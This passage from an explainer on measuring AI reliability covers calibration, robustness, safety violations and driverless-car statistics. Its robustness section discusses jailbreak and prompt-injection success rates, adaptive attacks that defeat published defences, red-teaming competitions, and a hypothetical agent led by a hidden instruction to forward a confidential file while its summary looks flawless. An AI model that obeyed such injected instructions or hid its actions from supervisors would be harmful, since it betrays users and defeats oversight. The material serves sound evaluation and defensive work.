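In the example, the system keeps 50 cases and gets 10 of them wrong. It would have got 15 of the other 50 wrong, so handing those to a person helps only if the person's error rate on them is below 30%.

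The person's error rate on all cases is a poor guide to *h*, because cases that are hard for the system are often hard for people too. A specialist who is wrong on 20% of all cases might be wrong on 35% of those the system hands over. The joint error rate would then be 27.5%, worse than the system alone. If *h* were 15%, the joint error rate would be 17.5%.

The specialist's workload also affects the joint error rate. At two minutes per case, 50 cases take an hour and forty minutes. If she has only an hour, she can handle 30 of them. If the system decides the other 20 itself, with its usual 30% error rate on such cases, the joint error rate rises from 17.5% to 20.5%, even with an *h* of 15%. She could also rush through all 50, but then *h* would probably rise. An evaluator therefore needs to measure *h* on the cases the threshold selects, at the pace needed to get through them in the time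 available.

Some evaluations ignore the person's errors. Traub and colleagues mention an "oracle-model collaborative" measure that sets errors on some of the cases to zero, which in effect assumes a reviewer who is always right.

### Advising: confidence a person can combine with their own

When the system advises a person, that person has to combine its confidence with their own judgement. Good calibration does not guarantee that they can do this. Suppose a doctor records her first impression of each of 200 patients before she sees the system's confidence that the patient has tuberculosis.

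| Doctor's first impression | Software's confidence 0.3 | Software's confidence 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Not suspicious | 14 of 80 ill (17.5%) | 30 of 50 ill (60%) |
| Suspicious | 16 of 20 ill (80%) | 30 of 50 ill (60%) |

The software is perfectly calibrated, since 30 of the 100 patients given a confidence of 0.3 are ill, as are 60 of the 100 given 0.6. The doctor's impression is also informative, because 66% of the patients she suspects are ill, compared with 34% of the others. Yet among the patients she suspects, those given the higher confidence are less likely to be ill. This could happen if, at 0.6, she and the software both respond to the same shadow on the film, often an old scar, while at 0.3 her suspicion comes from the patient's history. If immediate treatment is worthwhile only when the chance of illness exceeds 70%, she should treat the patients she suspects at 0.3 but not those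 at 0.6, which she would not do if she sensibly gave more weight to higher confidence.

In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) proved that there are infinitely many such cases, even when the system is perfectly calibrated and the person's own confidence is informative. They call the system's confidence aligned with the person's if the chance of the outcome never falls as both stay the same or rise. The maximum alignment error is the largest such fall, which is 0.20 in the table (from 80% to 60%). When the two are aligned, a person who trusts higher numbers more can reach the best possible decisions.

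One way to achieve alignment is to calibrate the system separately for each level of the person's own confidence. For the patients the doctor suspects, the software would then display 0.8 where it used to display 0.3. This requires the doctor to record her first impression before she sees the software's output.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez first tested the idea on existing data. In four tasks, 471 people judged the period of a painting, whether a text was sarcastic, which city a photograph showed, or whether a person's income exceeded $50,000, before and after seeing a classifier's confidence. People did better with advice on every task, but they outperformed the classifier only on cities, where alignment was best. The other tasks fit the theory less well. The maximum alignment error was lower for paintings (0.058) than for incomes (0.298), yet people with advice fell further short of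 the classifier on paintings (an area under the curve of 82.0% against 86.7%) than on incomes (79.9% against 80.0%). The tasks differ in many other ways, and the researchers called for a controlled experiment.

*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) describes an experiment with 703 people. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile and stated their confidence. They then saw the confidence of a perfectly calibrated AI and could change their guess. The researchers varied how well the AI's confidence aligned with participants' own by biasing which cards participants saw. When the first guess was not the best one, people in the two better-aligned groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to switch to the best guess.

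These groups saw different cards, so the difference between them may not come from alignment alone. A fourth group saw cards chosen in the same way as the worst-aligned group's, but with the AI recalibrated to participants' own confidence. Recalibration cut the maximum alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12 and improved final guesses by only about two percentage points. That gain is the better guide to what changing the display can achieve, at least while this much misalignment remains.

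A badly calibrated display may even improve people's own calibration more than a well-calibrated one. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the probability that white blood cells were cancerous, practised with a classifier that was 94% accurate, and then worked without it. One group saw confidence values that were too cautious for the classifier's accuracy, another saw well-calibrated values, and a third saw only its answers. Only the first group's calibration improved. The calibration term of its Brier score fell from 0.063 to about 0.041, as people learned to give fewer extreme estimates. Accuracy rose by three or four points in all three groups, with no clear difference between them. The experiment measured what people learned, so it doesn't show which display is best while the classifier is advising them.

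### The trust scores of 2018 and 2020

*To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2018) proposed a "trust score", intended as a better signal than the classifier's own confidence and based on distances to the training examples. The method first discards the most isolated examples of each class, which may be outliers. It then divides a new case's distance to the nearest other class by its distance to the predicted class. If a chest X-ray lies at distance 3 from the nearest healthy example and 6 from the nearest tuberculosis example, a prediction of "healthy" scores 2 and a prediction of "tuberculosis" scores 0.5. A low score means that the X-ray looks more like another class, so the prediction may be wrong.

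The score distinguished right from wrong predictions better than the classifier's own confidence did on five small benchmark datasets. It offered little or no improvement on larger image datasets, and the result on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, was essentially negative. The score's advantage also shrank as classifiers became more accurate. The theory guarantees only that a high-scoring prediction is likely to match the best possible classifier's, and even that classifier can be wrong on ambiguous cases.

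*How Much Can We Really Trust You?* (Wong, Wang and Hryniowski, 2020) scores each answer by whether its confidence was deserved. If *C* is the confidence, a right answer scores *C*^α and a wrong one (1 − *C*)^β, where α and β set the size of the reward and the penalty. The NetTrustScore is the average over all types of answer. Computing it requires knowing the right answer, so unlike the score of Jiang and colleagues, it can't flag a doubtful prediction on a new case.

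With α and β both at 1, as in the paper, the formula also rewards exaggeration. The 100 answers in the earlier example average 0.64. If the system claimed complete certainty every time, the average would rise to 0.75, although its answers would be no better. Honest confidence values of 0.8 and 0.7 would lower the average from 0.64 to 0.63. Wong and colleagues suggest a larger β for medical uses, to penalize overconfidence more, but a confidence of 1 would still maximize the expected score for any answer that is more likely right than wrong. The Brier score does not reward exaggeration in this way. On 2,500 images, the NetTrustScores of four networks ranged from 0.713 to 0.776 and ranked them in the same order as their accuracy.

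Despite their names, both scores concern trustworthiness, since neither measures anyone's attitude. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) later combined the two sources of information, a case's neighbours in the training data and the classifier's own output. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) compared confidence methods from four research fields that had rarely tested against each other. The comparison used images that differed from the training data in many ways. The best method overall was a simple baseline, the highest probability in the classifier's output. The paper also showed that a method's AUROC may rise even when the method harms the classifier, if the extra errors it causes are easy to detect.

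### How well language models state their confidence

Evaluators can measure a language model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to the words of its answer, or by asking it to state a percentage. The two measures may disagree, and users normally see only the text. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed public reports on recent models from nine families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The reports include results on dozens of benchmarks, but none includes calibration.

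Part of the miscalibration comes from the training that turns a text predictor into a helpful assistant. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) gave six openly available models multiple-choice questions before and after this training. In the usual chat format, the trained models' average accuracy was about five points higher than before, but their expected calibration error rose from 0.06 to 0.22.

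The same team asked models how likely a given answer was to be right, presenting it either as the model's own or as the user's. Average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher, depending on the measure, when the answer appeared to be the model's own. Presenting every answer as the user's therefore improves calibration without retraining.

Models also differ widely. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private four-option questions and required them to state their confidence in each answer as a percentage. Some questions could be answered only by someone who had been there, such as one about the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence would give a Brier score of 0.1875, and five models had higher, and so worse, scores. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, both at 0.103,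 while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367.

One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, had a Brier score of 0.105. The volunteer answered 70.5% of the questions correctly, and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 82.7% correctly. If each had always stated a confidence equal to their accuracy, their Brier scores would have been 0.208 and 0.143, so the volunteer's confidence contributed far more to the volunteer's score than Gemini's did to its own. The benchmark predates today's strongest models, and one volunteer's result is weak evidence about people in general.

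Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test using open problems in mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, they asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to state its chance on each. They excluded 13 that were already solved or badly formulated. The model's average forecast for the remaining 87 was 61.7%, but it settled only 9, or 10.3%. The expected calibration error was 0.513 and the Brier score was 0.351, worse than a forecast of 50% every time. Because the model had selected the problems using its own estimates, the list was likely to contain many whose chances it had overestimated.

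Even so, the AUROC was 0.714, although nine successes are too few to estimate it precisely. The model settled 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or more (24%) and 5 of the other 70 (7%). A mathematician could therefore use the forecasts to decide which problems to give the model first, but not to predict how many it would solve. Rabanser and colleagues found the reverse in recent agents tested on GAIA, whose calibration had improved but whose discrimination had not. Those agents' confidence helps an operator forecast how many tasks will fail, but not which ones.

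## Robustness: performance under changed inputs and under attack

A stated confidence of 0.9 is informative only while new cases resemble the ones on which someone checked it. After the clinic replaced its X-ray machine, the software could still report 0.9 but be right much less often. Robustness is how well performance holds up after such a change. Inputs may change because the world does, as with the new machine, or because people phrase and format the same request differently. Someone may also change them on purpose to make the system fail. Measures for these attacks differ from those for other changes because an attacker searches for the worst errors.

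### Natural shift

The usual measure is accuracy kept, which is the accuracy on changed inputs divided by the accuracy on the original ones. This ratio can make a large rise in errors look small. If the new machine tripled the clinic's error rate from 5.5% to 16.5%, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 83.5%, and the software kept 88% of it. The ratio can also hide a change in the kind of error. If the software missed 20 of the 100 ill patients instead of 10, and nothing else changed, it would keep 99% of its overall accuracy but only 89% of its accuracy on ill patients. A program that guesses at random keeps all of its accuracy under any change, so the ratio means little without the baseline.

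Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, computed this ratio for image classifiers under three shifts. Two were real shifts; for a classifier that detects breast cancer in tissue slides, for example, each set of images came from a hospital that had supplied no training images. The third was a mild artificial corruption of the images. How well a classifier coped with one shift only weakly predicted how well it coped with another, so a test on artificially degraded films can't replace a test on films from the new machine. The researchers averaged the three ratios because they wanted models that do well under all three shifts, but a clinic about to install a particular machine needs the ratio for that machine.

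### Rewording and reformatting

A booking agent should do the same thing whether a customer writes "cancel my flight" or "I won't be needing the flight after all". To test this, evaluators reword each request in several ways that leave the correct answer unchanged, then measure how much of its accuracy the system keeps. Some of the agents Rabanser and colleagues tested lost much of their accuracy on reworded requests. A stricter measure counts a request as passed only if the system handles every version correctly. A system that gets each version right 95% of the time, independently, would pass only about 60% of requests with ten versions. Part of that loss is unrelated to wording, because ten runs of an identical request would also produce some failures. The baseline therefore needs as many runs of the original request as there are versions.

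Measured robustness also depends on who writes the altered text. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) compared people and language models that paraphrased statements to mislead a classifier of truthful and deceptive text. The classifier's AUROC, which measures how well it ranks one kind of statement above the other, was 0.59 after the human edits and 0.77 after the models' edits. People needed more attempts to reach their largest effect, about 4.5 on average compared with 3.0 for the models.

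After the models' edits, the classifier labelled nearly everything truthful, recognising 96% of truthful statements but only 9% of deceptive ones. Its AUROC was 0.77, so moving the cut-off would recover much of the lost accuracy. After the human edits, it recognised just under half of each kind, and no cut-off would have helped much. The comparison was exploratory, and the human editors, unlike ordinary users, were trying to fool the classifier. Still, an evaluator who had tested only with machine-written paraphrases would have overestimated the classifier's robustness.

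### The worst change within a limit

Someone attacking an image classifier looks for the change that does most damage while remaining hard to see. Let ε be the largest change allowed to any pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Worst-case accuracy at ε, also called adversarial accuracy, is the share of test images that the classifier gets right under every permitted change. If *f* is the classifier, *x* an image, *y* its correct label and δ the change, an image counts only if

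*f*(*x* + δ) = *y* for every δ whose largest pixel change is at most ε.

Corso and colleagues set ε at 3/255, or three of the 255 steps between black and white in an ordinary digital image.

Evaluators run attack programs and count the images that are still classified correctly, because nobody can try every permitted change. The result is an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, since a better attack might cause more errors. A mathematical proof can provide a lower limit. The certified radius of an image is a distance within which changes provably cannot alter the classifier's output. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of images that the classifier gets right and whose certified radius is at least that large.

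Randomised smoothing is one way to obtain such a radius for a large network. The evaluator adds random noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. If that answer has a probability *p* above one half, the certified radius is

*R* = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and *p* = 0.9, the radius is 0.32. The distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. On a film of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, changing every pixel by 3/255 amounts to a distance of 11.8, about 37 times the certified radius. More noise can enlarge the radius, but it also makes the images harder to classify. The certificate covers only small pixel changes, too, and a new X-ray machine may alter every pixel by far more.

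ISO/IEC 24029, the international series of standards on the robustness of neural networks, groups assessment methods as statistical, formal or empirical. Statistical methods compute scores from test data, such as how much accuracy a network keeps when its inputs change. Formal methods prove properties such as a certified radius, and empirical methods include field trials. The part on formal methods appeared in 2023.

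### Attack success and the number of attempts

Changes to text have no natural unit like the brightness of a pixel, so evaluators of language models usually report an attack success rate. The attack may be a jailbreak, in which a user tries to get the model to do something its developer forbids, or a prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email. The rate is usually the share of the attacker's goals that are achieved, rather than the share of attempts that succeed, and a goal often counts as achieved if any one of many attempts works. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*, as for pass@k. An attack that works 2% of the time has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts and an 87% chance in 100 attempts.

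Published comparisons often ignore this. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined a study that reported 89% success for its own method and 31% for an older one. The new method had 392 responses to choose from for each request, while the older one had only one. With a 1% chance of success per attempt, 392 attempts would produce at least one success 98% of the time, so the comparison could not show which method was better. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B, an older open model, 50 times each with output randomness set very high. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best of 17 elaborate methods in another study had scored 88% on the same model, though with a different judge.

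Real attempts are rarely independent, and *p* differs from goal to goal. A 2% average could mean that every goal has a 2% chance, or that one goal in fifty always succeeds and the rest never do. In the second case, making 100 attempts at each goal achieves no more than making one. VentureBeat, a technology news site, published figures between these extremes from Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, prompt injections succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. The formula would have reached 79% after only eight attempts, so some scenarios must have been much more resistant than the average suggests. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%. The success rate also depends on the setting, as no attack succeeded in 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment.

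*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends reporting the attack success rate both per attempt and cumulatively, along with how varied the attempts were and when the testers stopped. Testers can also report the number of attempts needed to reach a chosen cumulative success rate, which *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) calls Budget@τ. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, reaching a 90% chance of at least one success takes 114 attempts. Some attempts take far more computing power than others, so *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) plots risk against the computing power the attacker has used.

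### Deciding what counts as a success

A program usually judges whether each attack worked. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three small open models, using 50 harmful requests. One attack had a success rate of 96.0% when the judge only looked for refusal phrases, and 2.7% when the judge was a language model that checked whether the response was specific and convincing. The team read 50 of the final responses to this attack and found that 31 only restated the request.

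The choice of judge also changed the result of a test that used no attack method. Llama 2 complied with none of the 50 requests when the team sent each one once. When the team collected 100 responses to each unchanged request, the phrase-matching judge counted all 50 requests as successes and the language-model judge counted 25. The true number may be lower than 25, because some of the responses were incoherent or off topic and nobody had checked the language model's accuracy as a judge.

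Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of a judge's errors on a single-attempt rate. If α is the true success rate, *t* the share of real successes that the judge recognises and *f* the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes, the expected reported rate is

*t*α + *f*(1 − α).

Suppose attacks succeed 50% of the time against each of two systems. If the judge recognizes 90% of successful attacks on the first system (*t* = 0.90) and wrongly counts 30% of failed ones as successes (*f* = 0.30), the reported success rate is 60%. If *t* = 0.76 and *f* = 0.16 on the second, the reported rate is 46%. The second system looks safer, although the judge is 80% accurate on both. False positives distort results more when the measure is whether any of many attempts succeeds. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of failed attacks as successes, independently each time, it has a 63% chance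 of reporting at least one success in 100 attempts against a system that resists every attack.

The goals may be badly chosen. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one widely used set of "harmful" requests includes questions such as how to use adult dating apps successfully. They judged only one of ten requests that supposedly broke OpenAI's rules on political activities to be a clear violation. A model that answers the other nine has a higher attack success rate, even though it does nothing its developer forbids.

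### Attackers who adapt

Many evaluations use a fixed set of attacks that worked on earlier models. Such a set is easy to run and repeat, but developers can train against it, and a real attacker who fails will try something else. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks, which the team tailored to each defence, succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. On one benchmark, two defences let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks but over 95% of the adaptive ones.

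Newer models show the same gap at lower rates. AI4I (2026), an Italian research institute, made roughly 50,000 attempts with fixed templates against each of three frontier models, and at most 0.2% succeeded. Nearly all the confirmed jailbreaks came from attacks that an attacking model revised after each refusal, and these usually succeeded within one or two revisions. A test can also overstate robustness if its search for attacks is weak. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found that training a model against attacks seemed to help much more when the test attack had a small computing budget than when it had a large one.

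Researchers have not settled whether people or programs make better attackers. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 security challenges. Their employer, the security company Dreadnode, hosted the challenges online for 400 days. Users succeeded in 1.97% of attempts but eventually solved 48.8% of the challenges they took on. They solved 69.5% when they used some automation and 47.6% when they worked by hand. Manual attackers were sometimes faster when they succeeded, particularly on challenges that required creative reasoning.

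The users chose their own methods, and those who wrote programs may have been more skilled or more determined. The researchers also inferred automation partly from the number of requests, labelling any session with more than 1,000 requests automated and any with ten or fewer manual. The comparison is therefore partly between many attempts and few. Nasr and colleagues report that human experts still routinely succeed where automated attacks fail. In their competition, which had over 500 participants, people succeeded in every scenario, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none.

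*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports another competition, in which 464 people attacked 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, at least once against every model. The success rate ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model. Participants saw the response to each of their 271,588 attempts and submitted 67,634 attempts for judging. Overall, 3.2% of attempts succeeded, but the rate is four times as high (12.8%) if only submissions are counted.

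*Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which helped to analyse the competition's results, reports that attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on weaker ones too, but not the other way round. A fixed set of attacks collected from weak models will therefore make a stronger model look safer than it is.

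### Five properties in over 500 models

Corso and colleagues also asked whether models that do well on one of five properties tend to do well on the others: accuracy on familiar data, accuracy kept under natural shift, accuracy kept under attack, calibration, and the ability to detect inputs unlike the training data, such as a satellite photograph given to an animal classifier. They used 234 models from earlier research and trained 287 more. Each model identified animal species in photographs from automatic cameras, land use in satellite images, or breast cancer in slides of lymph node tissue.

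The researchers grouped the models by training approach and subtracted each group's average before looking for correlations, so that differences between approaches would not create spurious ones. Most pairs of properties then had an *R*² below 0.2, meaning that one accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in the other. There were a few exceptions. Models that kept more accuracy under natural shift were also better calibrated on all three tasks, and more accurate models tended to be slightly less robust to attack.

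Improving one property does not necessarily affect the others. Developers can therefore fix calibration, for example, without harming accuracy, but buyers cannot reliably infer an unmeasured property from the other scores. Some training methods did affect several properties at once. Adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data, was the only approach that consistently improved robustness to attack, but on the animal photographs it reduced both ordinary accuracy and robustness to shift. Combining the outputs of several models improved every property except the detection of unfamiliar inputs. The low correlations may hold only for the range of scores these models reached, and all the models were image classifiers.

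Later work on language-model agents supports the same conclusion. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a competition in which people made 1.8 million prompt injection attempts against 22 models, over 60,000 of which succeeded. Robustness barely correlated with a model's capability, its size or the computing power it used to answer. A model can also do well at resisting one kind of misuse and worse at resisting another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as its predecessor, or better, on every prompt injection test. Yet in tests of the model as an agent, without the safeguards used in production, it refused malicious requests from users less often than any other model in the comparison.

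### What changes when people take part

When the software advises a doctor, the relevant figure is the joint accuracy they maintain. Suppose that with the old machine she corrected 40% of the software's wrong outputs and wrongly changed 1% of its right ones, for a joint error rate of 4.2%. The new machine raises the software's own error rate to 16.5%. If she still wrongly changes 1% of the right outputs, the new joint error rate depends on how many of the wrong ones she corrects.

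| Wrong outputs corrected after the change | Joint error rate | Joint accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 5.8% | 98% |
| 40% | 10.7% | 93% |
| 10% | 15.7% | 88% |

She might correct more errors than before if the new films look odd enough to put her on her guard, or fewer if the new errors look plausible or she has stopped checking after months of good results. The software keeps 88% of its accuracy in all three rows, so we can't tell from that figure which will happen.

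Users also vary their requests in ways that a perturbation set misses. They leave out the booking number, paste in half an email, or change their minds after the agent's third reply. The set contains only the changes its makers thought of, and its requests are usually fixed in advance, whereas a real user reacts to what the system has just done. Field trials can capture some of this variation, and NIST's contextual robustness index draws on tests with people as well as tests of the model alone.

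A person can catch a failure only if it is visible. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* points out that users tend to see only an agent's final response. If a hidden instruction makes an agent forward a confidential file while summarising an inbox, the summary may still be flawless, and a careful reader will approve it. A supervisor who can see the agent's actions has a better chance of noticing that the file was forwarded.

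Supervisors can also limit the number of attempts. An attack that works 2% of the time has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, but at most an 18% chance if a supervisor blocks the attacker after ten failures and the attacker doesn't return under another name. When someone jailbreaks a system that gives advice, nobody in the conversation provides this protection, because the person who receives the output is the attacker and doesn't want to correct it.

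## Safe functioning without a person: violations, severity and rare failures

When a system acts alone, nobody corrects its mistakes or blocks an attacker, so the severity of the mistakes matters as much as their number. A refund agent may pay one customer $5 too much and delete another customer's account. An error rate counts these errors equally. Safety engineers instead measure risk, which in its simplest form is the probability of a harmful event multiplied by its severity.

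### Violation rate, severity and their product

A violation is an action or output that breaks a stated safety constraint, such as "never delete a customer's record". The violation rate is the share of tasks with at least one violation. To measure severity, evaluators weight each kind of violation. Rabanser and colleagues use 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high, and score each task by its worst violation. Mean severity is the average score of the tasks with a violation. Multiplying it by the violation rate gives the expected harm per task. Rabanser and colleagues found that violations became rarer in newer agents.

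Suppose an agent handles 1,000 requests and commits violations in 20 of them, 12 of low severity, 6 of medium and 2 of high. Its violation rate is 2%, its mean severity is (12 × 0.25 + 6 × 0.5 + 2 × 1)/20 = 0.4, and its expected harm per request is 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.008. If engineers then prevent all 12 low-severity violations, mean severity rises to 0.625, although the agent has become safer. Expected harm correctly falls to 0.005.

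Multiplying the violation rate by severity also loses information. If system C commits violations of severity 0.5 in 1% of tasks, and system D commits violations of severity 1 in 0.5% of tasks, both have an expected harm of 0.005. Over 100,000 tasks, C causes 1,000 medium-severity violations and D causes 500 high-severity ones. These are equally harmful only if a high-severity violation is twice as bad as a medium-severity one. If a medium-severity violation costs $100 and a high-severity one costs $10,000, C costs an average of $1 per task and D costs $50. A company can replace the severity weights with dollar costs, but it will have little data on the rarest and most expensive events, which may account for most of the average cost.

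Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score for a similar reason. Averaging would barely lower the score of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1%. They treat any decline in the safety metrics as a breach of a hard constraint, which no improvement elsewhere can offset.

Low violation rates are also difficult for an automatic judge to measure, because its false alarms can far outnumber the real violations, just as the X-ray software's false alarms far outnumbered the real cases when tuberculosis was rare. A person can read the flagged tasks and discard the false alarms, but this won't recover the violations the judge missed.

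### Limits on the worst outcomes

In industries where failures can kill people, engineers set a separate limit for each class of outcome, with stricter limits for worse outcomes. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, and no number of on-time arrivals makes up for missing that target.

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety equipment, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). A level applies to one safety function, such as closing a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. Engineers choose the level by estimating how much harm the hazard would cause, and how often, without the function. The level limits how often the function may fail dangerously.

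| Level | Function that acts on demand | Function in frequent or continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Under 1 in 10 demands | Under 1 in 100,000 hours |
| SIL 2 | Under 1 in 100 | Under 1 in 1 million hours |
| SIL 3 | Under 1 in 1,000 | Under 1 in 10 million hours |
| SIL 4 | Under 1 in 10,000 | Under 1 in 100 million hours |

The pressure valve may have to act once a year, so its limit is per demand. A controller that keeps a reactor cool works all the time, so its limit is per hour. The choice of unit matters a great deal for software, because a low failure rate per request can be a high rate per hour. If an agent fails dangerously once in 10,000 requests and handles 1,000 requests an hour, it fails every ten hours on average, which is 10,000 times the hourly limit for the lowest level.

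Nobody can confirm the strictest limits on failure rates by testing alone, because a billion flight hours would take 1,000 aircraft about 114 years of continuous flying. Engineers instead combine the measured failure rates of components with an analysis of how the components might fail together. A neural network has no separate parts with known failure rates, so evidence about its rare failures has to come mostly from running the whole system many times.

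### The rule of three

If a system fails with probability *p* on each of *n* independent trials, the chance that it never fails is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance is only 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the rule of three, a tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 trials. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 47,400 trials in total, with no other failures. A system that issues no wrong refunds in 2,000 requests could still have a failure rate of up to 0.15% at the same confidence level, or about 150 wrong refunds in the next 100,000 requests.

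Testers can misuse the rule by fixing the system after each failure and starting again until a version passes. A version that fails on average once in 10,000 trials has a 5% chance of completing 30,000 without a failure. If they test 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

The trials also have to be independent and representative of real use. Repeating 300 requests 100 times each produces 30,000 trials but provides little evidence about failures that only other requests would trigger. And the tester has to notice every failure. If a log records only half of them, the tester needs 60,000 trials with no logged failures to support the same claim.

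The most commonly violated assumption is that *p* stays the same. Pan and colleagues argue that evidence about an AI system expires when its model, its tools or the documents it draws on change, and that engineers must retest whatever the change could affect. A company that handles 5,000 requests a month and updates its agent monthly will never collect 30,000 trials on one version. It can count older trials only if it has good reason to think that the updates did not make dangerous failures more likely. A change of use has the same effect as an update. An agent's clean record on domestic bookings is little evidence of how safely it will handle international ones, even if its software is identical.

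### Driverless cars: how many miles are enough?

Driverless cars are the best-measured case, because their operators count miles as well as crashes and the results can be compared with those of human drivers. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that they are safer. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate is lower. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

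Estimating the death rate to within 20% takes much longer. The relative margin of error on a count of *N* events is about 1.96/√*N*, so a 20% margin requires about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that many deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars 400 years to drive. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving before release. But injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a fleet's injury rate is below the human one.

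Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is about the distance in Kalra and Paddock's first calculation. But Waymo combines deaths with serious injuries in its comparison, so the comparison does not test the death rate separately.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
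|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo reports 55 fewer of the most serious crashes than average drivers would have had, which implies about 3 crashes instead of about 58. This difference is far too large to be luck, even though a count of 3 is small. If the benchmark is exact, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 85% to 99%.

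The results for single cities are less certain. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta because it had none there. The rule of three gives an upper bound on the serious-crash rate in each city.

| City | Miles driven (millions) | Human benchmark (per million miles) | Upper bound for Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
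| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.22 | 0.35 |

In Los Angeles, even the upper bound is far below the human rate. Austin is borderline, because the two-sided interval that Waymo uses replaces the 3 in the rule with 3.7, which raises the bound to just above the benchmark. In Atlanta, average drivers would have had about 1.9 serious crashes over the same distance, and a fleet no safer than them would have had a 15% chance of having none. Waymo's record there on less serious injuries is much stronger evidence, since those crashes happen often enough to be counted.

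### Matching the human benchmark

Waymo takes its human benchmark from police crash reports and mileage data for the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles on the types of road its taxis use, excluding freeways. It then weights the data by where its taxis drive, because dense city districts usually have more crashes per mile than quiet ones.

The fleet's crash rate and the human benchmark must also use the same unit. Crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so the number of vehicles in crashes is higher than the number of crashes. In 2022, American drivers had 1.9 crashes per million miles, and 3.3 vehicles were in crashes per million miles. Waymo counts its own vehicles in crashes, so the second figure is the right kind of benchmark. Compared with the first, a fleet exactly as safe as the average driver would seem to crash almost twice as often.

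People also leave many crashes unreported, whereas Waymo has to report even minor ones to the federal road safety regulator. Officials estimate that police never hear of 32% of injury crashes, and Waymo raises the any-injury benchmark to compensate. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not adjust the benchmarks for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes those comparisons less favourable to its cars.

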